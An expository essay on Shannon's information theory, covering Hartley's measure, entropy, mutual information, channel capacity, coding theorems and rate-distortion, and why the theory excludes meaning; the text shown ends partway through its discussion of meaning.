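# Shannon information and meaning: what information theory measures, and what "information processing" claims can draw from it

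## The communication problem Shannon set himself

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with measuring, storing and transmitting information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The theory measures how much information a source of messages produces and how much a line can carry, and modems and compressed file formats rest on it. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers also adopted its vocabulary, so it is now common to read that a brain or an artificial neural network "processes information" or uses a "code". How far Shannon's mathematics can support such claims depends on what it measures, and Shannon devised the measure for people who built telegraph and telephone systems.

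Those engineers had to design a line before anyone used it. A customer might send a stock price today and a birthday greeting tomorrow, and the cable had to carry both faithfully. Shannon states the task as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another point. The equipment has to work for every possible selection, because nobody knows in advance which one will come. The engineer therefore needs to know the range of messages customers might send, but not what any particular customer will send.

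In information theory, a message is the item selected from a set of possible items, whatever it stands for. It need not consist of words. Shannon's examples include the letters fed into a teletype machine, the changing air pressure at a telephone mouthpiece, and the changing light intensity at each point of a television picture.

### One telegram, five parts

Suppose that in 1948 a woman in Chicago wires "ARRIVE TUESDAY" to her brother in Boston. Shannon divides any communication system into five parts, and her telegram passes through all of them.

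The woman is the *information source*. She selects the message, a sequence of letters, from all the sequences she might have written on the form. A clerk with a telegraph key is the *transmitter*, and turns the message into a signal that can travel, here a train of dots, dashes and spaces. The clerk follows a code, a mapping from messages to signals, which in this case is Morse code. The wire between the two offices is the *channel*, the medium that carries the signal. A beam of light or a band of radio frequencies could also be the channel. In Boston, a second clerk is the *receiver*, and reverses the code to turn the arriving pulses back into letters. The brother is the *destination*.

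Shannon's diagram has one more box, a noise source, with an arrow into the channel. Noise affects the message only by changing the signal. In Morse code, E is a single dot and T is a single dash, so if interference stretches the dot into a dash, the Boston clerk may write TUTSDAY. The brother knows the days of the week and will probably correct the word, but only after the receiver has turned the signal back into a message.

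The five parts are roles, and different equipment can fill them. In telephony the transmitter only changes sound pressure into a proportional electric current. The destination can be a person or a thing. To apply the diagram, someone must specify the set of possible messages and which piece of equipment has to recover them. A telegraph company settles both points before it serves its first customer.

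### Hartley's count of selections

Twenty years before Shannon's paper, Hartley (1928), another Bell engineer, had worked out how to measure what such a system carries. In *Transmission of Information*, he wanted to compare telegraphy, telephony, picture transmission and television on one scale, which he hoped would also expose fallacies in the theory behind proposed systems. He first had to define "information", because in common use it is "a very elastic term".

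Hartley began with how people communicate. They share a stock of symbols, the sender selects one after another, and each selection rules out the symbols that could have been chosen instead. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruits and every other sort of object. The second directs attention to some property of apples, and the third rules out other colors. The sentence leaves the size of the apples open. The precision of the information thus depends on what else the speaker could have said, and Hartley proposed to base his measure on the number of alternative sequences.

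But that number varies with the people communicating. Two speakers with no common language have almost no symbols available to them, however good the telephone line between them. Hartley wanted to isolate a property of the line, so he described an undersea telegraph cable. The sending operator has a key with three positions, for positive voltage, negative voltage and no voltage. At the far end, an instrument traces the arriving current on photosensitive tape. Hartley then replaced the operator with a machine that sets the key at random, according to which of three pockets a ball rolls into. With a short cable, anyone can read the key positions off the trace. A longer cable smears the trace, so the reader has to take care, and a still longer one smears it so much that the reader can't tell the positions apart.

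Reading the trace takes no knowledge of Morse code, and it is equally difficult whether a person or the ball chose the positions. A trained operator would call the ball's output unintelligible. Hartley explained that operators have agreed on meanings for only some of the possible sequences, and that operators using another code would have picked different ones. He concluded that an engineer estimating the cable's capacity should eliminate "psychological factors" by ignoring interpretation and treating every selection as arbitrary. The only test is whether the person at the far end can distinguish the result of one selection from that of any other.

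A key with three positions gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible sequences in two selections, and a key with *s* distinguishable positions gives *s*ⁿ in *n* selections. Hartley considered using this number as the amount of information but rejected it, because each further selection would add more than the one before. He granted that something similar happens in conversation, where a single "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion can be extraordinarily significant. But the second ten-word telegram of the day is no harder to transmit than the first, so for an engineer, twice as many selections should mean twice as much information.

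Hartley added a second requirement: if two systems offer the same number of possible sequences, they should count as carrying the same amount. Plus Magazine's *Information* illustrates it with two machines. One has two symbols and sends strings of four; the other has four symbols and sends strings of two. Each can produce 16 different strings (2⁴ = 4² = 16), so four selections on the first machine must equal two selections on the second, and one selection among four symbols must be worth two selections between two. The logarithm is the only kind of function that meets both requirements for every size of alphabet and every length of string. Hartley's measure is

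*H* = *n* log *s*,

the number of selections multiplied by the logarithm of the number of symbols available at each.

The formula applies to continuous signals as well as telegraph keys. A speech wave is a continuous curve, but it allows only a finite number of selections because the sender can't control it perfectly and the line distorts it. Hartley compared the sender to a cyclist trying to follow a winding line with handlebars that lock into a limited number of positions. How closely the wheel keeps to the line depends on how many positions there are and how often the rider resets the handlebars. A curve known with limited accuracy is equivalent to a finite series of steps, each with a finite number of possible heights. Similarly, a picture can be divided into small squares, and its information is the number of squares times the logarithm of the number of shades that a viewer can tell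 apart in each.

### Thirty-two cards and the bit

A card game shows what the logarithm does. One player draws a card from a pack of 32, with four suits running from seven to ace, and another has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The best strategy is to halve the number of remaining cards with each question. Asking whether the card is red leaves 16 cards. If it is red, asking whether it is a heart leaves 8, and then asking whether it is a ten or lower leaves 4. Two more halvings leave one card, so the guesser needs five questions in all.

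The base-2 logarithm of 32 is 5, the number of halvings needed to get from 32 possibilities to one. Doubling the pack to 64 cards adds only one question, and a pack of a million different cards would take twenty. Logarithms turn the multiplication of possibilities into the addition of questions, so they satisfy Hartley's requirement that every selection add the same amount.

Each of the five answers settles one bit. A bit is the unit of information, the amount settled by a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon credits the word, a contraction of "binary digit", to the statistician J. W. Tukey. In his MIT report *The Transmission of Information*, Fano (1949) also starts with a choice between two equally likely possibilities and builds up to larger sets. Hartley had left the base of his logarithm open, because changing the base only changes the size of the unit, like switching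 from miles to kilometers.

The 32 cards match the 32 characters of the printing telegraph that Hartley discussed, where each character consists of five successive pulses and each pulse has one of two current values (2⁵ = 32). Shannon likewise treats each of the teletype's 32 symbols as representing five bits, so a machine that sends *n* symbols a second can carry at most 5*n* bits a second. The same arithmetic applies to storage in relays, which are switches with two stable positions. One relay can hold one bit, and each relay added to a bank doubles the bank's number of states and adds one bit to its capacity.

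An amount of information need not be a whole number of bits. The digit wheel of a mechanical desk calculator has ten positions, and Shannon gives its capacity as about 3⅓ bits. Three such wheels together have 1,000 positions. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 1,024 positions, so they are enough for three wheels, an average of 3⅓ questions per wheel.

### From counting to weighing

In the card game, every card was equally likely. A *probability distribution* lists the possibilities and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. For a well-shuffled pack the distribution is flat, with a probability of 1/32 for every card. The condition that all possibilities are equally likely is easy to overlook in practice. The Lenkurt Demodulator (1965), a newsletter for communications engineers, explains that the presence or absence of one pulse picks out one message from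 two, and that two pulses pick out one from four "equally possible" messages. If the pulse arrives 99 times in 100, its arrival conveys much less than one bit, although the equipment still has two states.

Suppose the person drawing the card instead chooses the ace of spades half the time, with the other half spread evenly over the remaining 31 cards. A guesser who knows this should start with "Is it the ace of spades?" Half the games end there. In the others, the guesser still faces 31 cards and usually needs six questions in total, one more than the halving method needs. The average falls to about three and a half questions, but Hartley's count is still five bits because the pack still has 32 cards.

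Hartley's 1928 measure has a gap because, as Plus Magazine points out, it gives every symbol the same value. Hartley knew that telegraph traffic uses some letters more than others. He treated this as a restriction on the operator, who must not choose the long characters more often than their average rate if the message is to fit its allotted time. He preferred to count the elementary pulses. Shannon included the frequencies in his description of the source. In English, E turns up more often than Q, and the pair TH more often than XP. A designer who knows such statistics can send the same traffic through a smaller channel by giving short signals to common messages and long signals to rare ones.

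Telegraphers already did this by rule of thumb. Morse code uses a single dot for E and longer sequences for Q, X and Z. Commercial codes replaced common words and phrases with groups of four or five letters. For standard greetings and anniversary wishes, the telegraph companies of Shannon's day sent a short sequence of numbers in place of a sentence or two. If an office offered 32 equally popular greetings, five bits would identify any of them. Spelling out a 40-character greeting on a teletype, at five binary pulses per character, takes 200 pulses. The recipient reads the same sentence either way, but spelling it out takes more pulses because the equipment must be able to send any string of 40 characters, not just one of 32 greetings.

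Shannon models a source as a process that generates symbols one by one according to probabilities, which may depend on the symbols that came before. In one of his simple examples, the source picks among five letters with probability 0.2 each. Another source uses the same five letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In a third, with three letters, A is never followed by A and is followed by B four times out of five. Hartley's formula gives the first two sources the same value. Shannon's measure, entropy, is an average over the probabilities, and it is lower for the second source because that source's output is easier to guess.

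The probabilities describe what someone outside the source knows about the message traffic. A woman sending a telegram from Chicago knows what it will say, but the designer who has to provide for it and the clerk waiting for it in Boston do not. Shannon made two large additions to Hartley's scheme. He weighted the possible messages by their probabilities, and he included noise, which Hartley had left out to study the limits of the line itself.

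### Two senses of "information"

In everyday speech, information is what somebody learns or could look up about a subject. EBSCO's reference article *Information Content* lists among its broad senses the contents of a book, a speech, a company's balance sheet and a meteorologist's weather charts. Such information can be accurate or misleading, useful or stale. In the technical sense, information measures how much uncertainty a selection removes, given the other possible selections and their probabilities. Weaver (1949), who presented the theory to the readers of *Scientific American*, wrote that it has to do with "what you could say" more than with what you do say, and that the concept applies to the whole situation and not to the individual message. A choice between two equally likely telegrams carries one bit, whatever their contents. Someone at the Boston office who asks whether there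 is any information from Chicago wants to know what the telegram says, while an engineer who asks how much information came in wants a number of bits, which can be calculated from the company's traffic statistics without reading the telegram.

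## Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

To get from traffic statistics to a number of bits, Shannon needed a formula that takes a list of probabilities and returns a single number. He called the number *H* and wrote down three conditions that a reasonable measure of uncertainty ought to meet:

1. Continuity: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in *H*.
2. Growth: when all the options are equally likely, *H* increases with the number of options.
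3. Grouping: when someone splits a choice into two successive choices, *H* for the whole equals *H* for the first choice plus *H* for the second, weighted by how often the second choice comes up.

Shannon illustrates grouping with three options whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone could choose among them in one step, or could toss a fair coin first. Heads selects the first option and ends the matter. Tails leads to a second choice between the other two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Each option comes up just as often by either route, so the two routes should count as equally uncertain:

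*H*(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = *H*(1/2, 1/2) + ½ *H*(2/3, 1/3).

The factor of ½ is there because the second choice happens only half the time. Shannon proved that just one formula meets all three conditions:

*H* = −*K* Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm and adds the results. Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so the minus sign makes the total positive. The constant *K* only sets the unit, and with base-2 logarithms and *K* = 1, *H* is in bits. In the example, the left side is ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 1.585 + ⅙ × 2.585 = 1.459 bits. On the right, the coin toss contributes 1 bit and the second choice contributes half of 0.918 bits, which also makes 1.459. Shannon named *H* the entropy of the set of probabilities, after a quantity of the same form in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat through the motion of particles.

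The proof begins with equally likely options. Picking one card from 32 amounts to five successive halvings, so by the grouping condition its *H* must be five times that of a choice between two options. A choice among ten options, such as the position of a digit wheel, doesn't break down into halvings. But three such choices have 1,000 possible outcomes, which is between 2⁹ and 2¹⁰, so by the growth condition *H* for one choice is between 3 and 3⅓ bits. Longer runs of choices narrow this range arbitrarily closely around log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. *H* must therefore be a logarithm when the options are equally likely.

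The result can be extended to unequal probabilities using the example of an urn with three red balls, two green and one blue. Drawing one of the six balls gives log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. The same choice can be made in two steps, first the color, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then the ball of that color. The second step gives log₂ 3 bits for red, log₂ 2 for green and 0 for blue, an average of 1.126 bits. Subtracting this from 2.585 leaves 1.459 bits for the color. A large enough urn can match any set of rational probabilities, and the continuity condition extends the result to irrational ones.

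Entropy is zero when one option is certain. It reaches its maximum, log *n*, when all *n* options are equally likely, and any change that evens out the probabilities raises it. For the pack in which the ace of spades turns up half the time, the formula gives 3.48 bits, close to the guesser's average number of questions. Shannon's five-letter source with equal probabilities has an entropy of 2.32 bits per letter, and his uneven one has 2.12. Only the probabilities enter the calculation, so swapping them among the letters would not change the entropy.

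### Rival measures and Shannon's own justification

The proof relies mainly on the grouping rule. A version of the theorem in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) assumes only continuity and the general form of that rule. Changing the rule gives different measures.

Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, considered a weaker demand: the entropy of two independent experiments, such as two separate coin tosses, should be the sum of their entropies. A whole family of formulas meets it,

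*H*α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ *pᵢ*ᵅ,

with a different measure for every positive value of α except 1. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's. With α = 2, the three-option example comes to 1.36 bits in one step, while adding up the two steps by Shannon's rule gives 1.42, so grouping fails.

The physicist Constantino Tsallis used another formula, (1 − Σ *pᵢ*^*q*)/(*q* − 1). *A generalized Faddeev's axiom and the uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* shows that a modified grouping rule singles it out in much the same way. The modified rule weights a second choice by the probability that it comes up, raised to the power *q*. If *q* = 2, a second choice that comes up half the time gets a weight of a quarter. With this formula, the entropies of independent experiments no longer add up. When *q* = 2, one fair coin toss scores 0.5 and two score 0.75.

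The right measure therefore depends on which conditions one finds reasonable, but Shannon did not rest his case on those conditions. He wrote that the uniqueness theorem is "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that he gave it mainly to make his definitions plausible. He thought their real justification would lie in their implications. Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics whose work *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics* discusses, later observed that a broad class of uncertainty measures shares most of the important implications Shannon drew from *H*. The exception is the theorem about how far messages can be compressed.

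### How short can the messages get?

Take a source that picks among four letters independently, A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, and C and D with 1/8 each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. The obvious binary code spends two digits on every letter. Shannon's code gives shorter signals to the commoner letters:

| Letter | Probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
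| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

No signal in the table is the beginning of another, so the receiver can divide up a run of digits without spaces. The string 0110100111, for example, can only be read as ACBAD. The average length is 1.75 digits per letter, which is exactly the entropy. Zeros and ones are equally common in the coded stream and independent of each other, so a second round of coding can't shorten it.

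According to the source coding theorem, no code that lets the receiver recover the messages from a source can average fewer binary digits per symbol than the source has bits of entropy per symbol. An engineer can get as close to this limit as desired by coding long enough runs of symbols together. Shannon stated the result for a noiseless line. If the line carries *C* bits a second and the source has an entropy of *H* bits per symbol, the line can transmit up to *C*/*H* symbols a second on average.

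This is because a thousand letters from the source above will contain about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Each sequence with exactly those counts has a probability of (½)⁵⁰⁰ × (¼)²⁵⁰ × (⅛)²⁵⁰, which is 1 in 2¹⁷⁵⁰. Sequences with roughly those counts account for nearly all the probability, so there must be roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them, out of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ sequences that the four letters could form. The engineer can number these typical sequences with about 1,750 binary digits and reserve longer signals for the rare exceptions. As the sequences get longer, the number of digits per letter that the exceptions add on average becomes negligible. This compression requires waiting for a long run of letters before sending anything, so efficient coding generally brings delay.

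The limit also depends on which statistics the designer uses. Shannon's example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. Its entropy is zero because a second machine at the receiving end could calculate the same digits, so no channel would be necessary. If a second machine is impractical, the designer can treat the digits as random, and each one then needs 3.32 bits. A code based on mistaken statistics uses more bits than necessary. If all four letters in the table were equally common, the code would average 2.25 binary digits per letter when two would be enough. The average number of bits used by a code designed for the wrong probabilities is called the cross-entropy.

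### What one variable reveals about another

So far, the signal received has been exactly the signal sent. When the line is noisy, an engineer also needs to know how much uncertainty about the message remains after the signal arrives.

Suppose a storm follows on one day in ten, so the entropy of "storm or no storm" is 0.47 bits. A barometer falls on one day in five, and a storm follows half of those falls but never comes without one. When the barometer falls, an observer becomes *more* uncertain about the storm, as the entropy rises to 1 bit. On the other days, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining entropy over all days is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits.

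That average is the conditional entropy of the weather *X* given the barometer *Y*, written *H*(*X*|*Y*) in modern notation. It is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Shannon showed that it is never larger than *H*(*X*), and equals it only when the variables are independent. A single observation can increase uncertainty, as the falling barometer does, but observations can't do so on average.

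Mutual information is the difference between the two, or the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

For the barometer, the mutual information is 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.27 bits a day. In his paper, Shannon writes the same quantity as *R*, the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information.

### A line with one error in a hundred

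Shannon calculated *R*, the rate at which information gets through, for a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second. The digits are independent, and zeros and ones are equally likely, so the source produces 1,000 bits a second. Noise flips one digit in a hundred.

Subtracting the ten wrong digits to get 990 bits a second overstates the rate, because the person at the receiving end doesn't know which ten are wrong. Shannon shows why subtraction fails by raising the noise until the received digits are unrelated to the transmitted ones. Half of them will still be correct by chance, so subtraction would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by disconnecting the line and tossing a coin.

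The correct amount to subtract is the conditional entropy of what was sent given what arrived, which Shannon called the equivocation. After a 0 arrives, the probability that the transmitter sent a 0 is 0.99 and that it sent a 1 is 0.01. The entropy of those two probabilities is 0.081 bits, or 81 bits a second at 1,000 digits a second. The line therefore transmits 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. With 50% errors, the equivocation is one bit per digit and the rate is zero.

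To show that 81 bits a second is the right amount to subtract, Shannon imagined an observer who can see both ends of the line and sends corrections over a separate channel. About ten digits in every thousand are wrong, and the observer has to report where they are. The smallest correction channel that can repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors has a capacity of 81 bits a second.

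### Capacity and the noisy-channel theorem

The rate of 919 bits a second depends on the source as well as the line. If the source sent only zeros, the same line would carry no information. Shannon defined channel capacity as the largest mutual information any source could achieve between the channel's input and output. For the line with 1% errors, equally likely zeros and ones achieve this maximum, so the capacity is 919 bits a second.

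Other channels reach capacity only when the symbols are used unequally. In one of Shannon's examples, the channel has three symbols. The first always arrives intact, but noise sometimes changes the second into the third or the third into the second. If this happens one time in ten, his formula gives a capacity of 1.29 bits per symbol, reached by using the first symbol about 41% of the time and each of the others about 30%. If the second and third symbols become indistinguishable, they act as a single symbol and the capacity falls to one bit per symbol.

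Capacity, defined so far only as the maximum of a formula, matters to engineers because of the noisy-channel coding theorem, which concerns how reliable communication can be. The obvious way to fight noise is repetition. MacKay (2003) considers a disk drive that flips 10% of the bits written to it. Storing every bit three times and taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to about 3%, but it takes three drives to hold one drive's worth of data. A drive fit for sale should have an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁵, which would take about sixty copies of each bit. Each further improvement in reliability needs more copies, so one would expect perfect reliability to reduce the rate of communication to zero.

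Shannon proved this expectation wrong. For any rate below the channel's capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes without lowering the rate further. A channel with 10% errors has a capacity of 0.53 bits per digit, so in principle two noisy drives could replace MacKay's sixty. Above capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare. If a source produces 1,000 bits a second and the line has a capacity of 919, the equivocation will be at least 81 bits a second, whatever the code.

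A few extra digits can do better than repetition, as in a code that Shannon credits to Richard Hamming. The example assumes an artificial kind of noise in which each block of seven digits arrives with either no error or one error in any of the seven positions, and these eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which one occurred takes three bits, which leaves four of the seven digits for the message, so the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit.

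The message goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The transmitter sets the digit in position 4 so that positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of ones. It sets position 2 in the same way for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and position 1 for positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. For the message 1011, the full block is 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, 0110001 arrives. The receiver repeats the three checks in the same order and writes 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The result is 110, binary for 6, the position of the error. The three check digits let the receiver correct every error this noise can cause, so the code reaches capacity exactly.

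For ordinary noise, Shannon didn't construct a good code. He showed that one must exist, by choosing codes at random and calculating how they perform on average. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) calls this perhaps his most ingenious idea. Consider blocks of 100,000 digits on the line with 1% errors:

- There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks. Because the noise flips about 1,000 digits in each, a given received block could plausibly have come from only about 2⁸¹⁰⁰ of them.
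- To send 0.9 bits per digit, the engineer needs 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different messages and assigns each one a block at random. The chance that any particular block now stands for a message is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.
- The receiver looks through the 2⁸¹⁰⁰ plausible blocks for one that stands for a message. The block actually sent is among them. The expected number of others is 2⁸¹⁰⁰ divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 2¹⁹⁰⁰, so the receiver will almost never confuse two messages.

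If randomly chosen codes do this well on average, at least one code must do at least as well. A few of that code's messages might still have high error rates, but the engineer can discard the worse half of the blocks. This halves the number of messages, so each block carries only one bit less.

The argument depends on long blocks because they make the amount of noise predictable. With 1% errors, a block of 100 digits contains one error on average, but about a quarter of such blocks contain two or more. A block of 100,000 digits nearly always contains between 900 and 1,100 errors, so a code designed for slightly more than 1% errors will almost always correct them. The receiver has to wait for the whole block before decoding it, a delay Shannon pointed out. He also conceded that his proof is no practical guide to building a code.

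*Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, 2010) shows that the best achievable rate is close to the capacity minus a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the block length. For the line with 1% errors, if one block in a thousand may be faulty, the formula gives about 715 bits a second for blocks of 100 digits, 855 for blocks of 1,000 and 899 for blocks of 10,000. At 1,000 digits a second, a block of 10,000 takes ten seconds to arrive. With very short blocks, no code can meet the error target at all, as calculations in *Channels That Die* (2011) show for a channel of this capacity. According to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), some well-known codes perform very close to the limit for short blocks.

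### Processing cannot add information

Suppose the Boston office forwards every digit it receives from Chicago to Portland, over a second line that also flips 1% of digits. A digit reaches Portland wrong if exactly one of the two lines flips it, which happens 1.98% of the time. The mutual information between what Chicago sent and what Portland received is about 860 bits a second, down from 919 in Boston. Boston could amplify the signal, rearrange the digits or run any calculation on them before sending them on, but the mutual information between Chicago and Portland could never exceed 919 bits a second.

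The general result is the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the source, *Y* a signal that depends on it, and *Z* anything produced from *Y* without further access to *X*. Then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

The proof starts from the fact that someone who already knows *Y* learns nothing more about *X* from *Z*, so *H*(*X*|*Y*,*Z*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*). Someone who knows *Z* can't become more uncertain about *X* on average by also learning *Y*, so *H*(*X*|*Y*,*Z*) ≤ *H*(*X*|*Z*). Together these give *H*(*X*|*Y*) ≤ *H*(*X*|*Z*), and subtracting both sides from *H*(*X*) gives the inequality, *I*(*X*;*Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*;*Z*).

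Error correction makes information easier to use without adding to it. The brother in Boston who corrects TUTSDAY has a more accurate text than the one the clerk handed over. But if the probabilities of the messages include his knowledge of the days of the week, the calculation already treats TUTSDAY as evidence for TUESDAY. Processing can also remove unwanted material, or put a signal into a form that a machine can handle, while the mutual information with the source stays the same or falls.

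### The same number in both directions

Shannon noted that his rate *R* can be written in three equivalent ways. One is the entropy of the input minus the uncertainty about the input given the output. Another is the entropy of the output minus the uncertainty about the output given the input. The third is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*,*Y*),

where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the pair. Swapping *X* and *Y* in this last formula changes nothing, so each variable carries exactly as much information about the other. The barometer provides 0.27 bits about the storm, and the storm provides 0.27 bits about the barometer.

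Mutual information therefore can't show which variable affects the other, or whether either does. Suppose Chicago now sends the same digits directly to Boston and to Portland, over two separate lines with 1% errors each. The two copies disagree when exactly one line has flipped a digit, which is again 1.98% of the time. The mutual information between the copies is 860 bits a second, the same as between Chicago and Portland when Boston was relaying the digits, even though nothing now passes between Boston and Portland.

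The two arrangements produce identical tables of probabilities, so an engineer could not tell them apart from any amount of traffic recorded at the two places. An experiment would distinguish them, because changing the digits in Chicago would change Portland's copy, but changing the digits that had arrived in Boston would not. Channel capacity does have a direction, because the engineer brings causal knowledge to the calculation by specifying which end is the input and how each input affects the output.

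### How many bits for a good enough copy

Requiring an exact copy makes sense for telegrams but not for speech. Air pressure varies continuously, so specifying a single value exactly would take infinitely many binary digits, which no noisy channel could carry. Shannon's response was that listeners need only a close enough copy of a continuous signal, which means someone has to define "close enough".

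Shannon used a distance function, ρ(*x*,*y*), to measure how undesirable it is to receive *y* when the source sent *x*. The average distance over all messages is the distortion. For an electrical signal, the distance might be the squared difference between the two waves, perhaps with some frequencies counting more than others. For speech, Shannon suggested an "intelligibility" criterion, the fraction of words that listeners misinterpret. He couldn't write that function down, but thought that enough experiments with listeners could determine it in principle.

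Once the user has chosen a distance function and a tolerable level of distortion, the number of bits needed is the minimum mutual information between original and copy, taken over all copying methods that stay within the tolerance. Shannon proved that a channel needs at least this much capacity, and that this much is enough. This work is now called rate-distortion theory. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the result as remarkable because the minimum is taken over methods that can involve chance, yet a deterministic code can achieve the same rate.

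For a source of random binary digits, with distortion measured as the fraction of wrong digits, a perfect copy requires one bit per digit. A copy with 1% errors requires 0.919 bits per digit, and one with 11% errors requires half a bit. A copy with 50% errors requires none, since the user can produce it by tossing a coin for each digit. For a continuous signal of white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies in its band, Shannon found a rate of *W* log₂(*Q*/*N*) bits a second, where *W* is the width of the band, *Q* is the power of the signal and *N* is the mean squared error that the user will accept. With a band of 3,000 cycles a second and an error of one hundredth of the signal power, the rate is about 20,000 bits a second. Each halving of the permitted error adds another 3,000 bits a second.

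The distance function brings the user's purposes into Shannon's theory. Suppose the four-letter source with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 reports on a boiler: A, B and C are different safe temperatures, and D means that the boiler is overheating. An engineer studying the boiler's performance wants every letter and needs 1.75 bits per report. A night watchman only wants to know whether to shut the boiler down, so confusing A, B and C with one another does no harm. With a distance function that ignores those mistakes, the same source needs only 0.54 bits per report.

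Shannon remarked that his theory of discrete messages had tacitly used a criterion of this kind, the fraction of wrong symbols. By that standard, receiving TUTSDAY for TUESDAY is as serious as a stockbroker receiving SELL 900 for SELL 100. The broker could ask for a distance function that penalizes a wrong numeral far more heavily than a wrong letter, and an engineer could then calculate the rate it requires. But the broker would have to set the penalties, because the probabilities of the telegrams don't determine how serious a mistake is.

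## Why the theory leaves meaning out

Shannon sets meaning aside on the first page of his 1948 paper. He writes that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to physical or conceptual entities or are correlated with them according to some system. For example, a stockbroker cares about the difference between SELL 900 and SELL 100 because the numerals stand for shares. Shannon calls such semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since the equipment has to handle any message a customer might choose.

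Shannon's description of meaning covers two relations, reference and correlation. The word "fire" refers to fire even when nothing is burning, so a telegram containing it can be false. Smoke is correlated with fire but refers to nothing. Shannon's mathematics does not represent reference, but it does measure correlation, as mutual information. Mutual information can relate a signal to things in the world if someone includes those things among the variables, as in the example of the storm and the barometer. On a telegraph line, the variables are the message sent and the signal received, and they do not include the shares on the exchange.

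### Two codebooks

Suppose an army headquarters sends its garrison one binary digit each morning. In the northern army's codebook, 1 means "attack" and 0 means "retreat". In the southern army's codebook, 1 means "retreat" and 0 means "attack". Both headquarters send a 1 on one morning in four, and on both lines noise flips one digit in ten. The probabilities for a single morning are the same in both armies:

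| | Received 1 | Received 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 1 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Sent 0 | 0.075 | 0.675 |

The digits sent have an entropy of 0.81 bits a morning, and the mutual information between the digits sent and received is 0.41 bits. Each digit stands for one order in the northern garrison's codebook and the opposite order in the southern garrison's, but engineers in both armies get the same figures because the calculation doesn't use the codebooks.

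The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling, meaning one that gives every message a new name and never gives two messages the same name. Each new name takes over the probability of the old one, so the entropy formula adds up the same terms. For mutual information, the data processing inequality supplies a short proof. Relabelling is an operation on the signal, so it can't increase the mutual information. Reversing the relabelling is also an operation on the signal, so the relabelling can't have reduced it either. (For continuous quantities, the entropy formula does depend on the scale: switching from volts to millivolts changes the result. Mutual information stays the same even then.)

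Merging messages lowers the entropy. If a headquarters orders a retreat half the time, an attack at dawn a quarter of the time and an attack at noon a quarter of the time, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If a clerk files both kinds of attack under one heading, the entropy falls to 1 bit. Entropy therefore depends on which messages count as different, but not on what any of them stands for.

The list of probabilities still contains meaning, since an entry might read "attack, 0.25". That meaning is lost when the formula adds up the terms, because the total doesn't show which term came from which message.

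Mutual information does not measure whether the garrison obeys its orders. Suppose the northern garrison receives the southern codebook by mistake, and the line now works perfectly. The garrison retreats when headquarters orders an attack and attacks when it orders a retreat. The mutual information between the orders and the garrison's movements is 0.81 bits, the maximum possible, because anyone watching the garrison could work out the order. With the right codebook and the noisy line, the garrison obeys nine times out of ten, but the mutual information is only 0.41 bits. The opposite movement counts as an error only if someone specifies that "retreat" is a bad copy of "attack", just as the broker had to set the penalties for a wrong numeral.

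### Three readings of one sentence

Three claims often travel together under the name of Shannon's exclusion of meaning:

- (a) An engineer can ignore meaning when designing a communication system.
- (b) Entropy and mutual information are not measures of meaning.
- (c) Information in Shannon's sense has no connection with meaning.

Shannon asserts that the engineer can ignore meaning. *Information-theoretic philosophy of mind* traces this idea to the practical need of Nyquist, Hartley and Shannon for an exact measure of transmission capacity that would hold for any technology. But the engineer can ignore meaning only after someone has supplied the set of messages, their probabilities and the tolerance for error, which may require considerable attention to meaning. For example, a telegraph company that reduced birthday greetings to numbers first had to find out what people like to say on birthdays.

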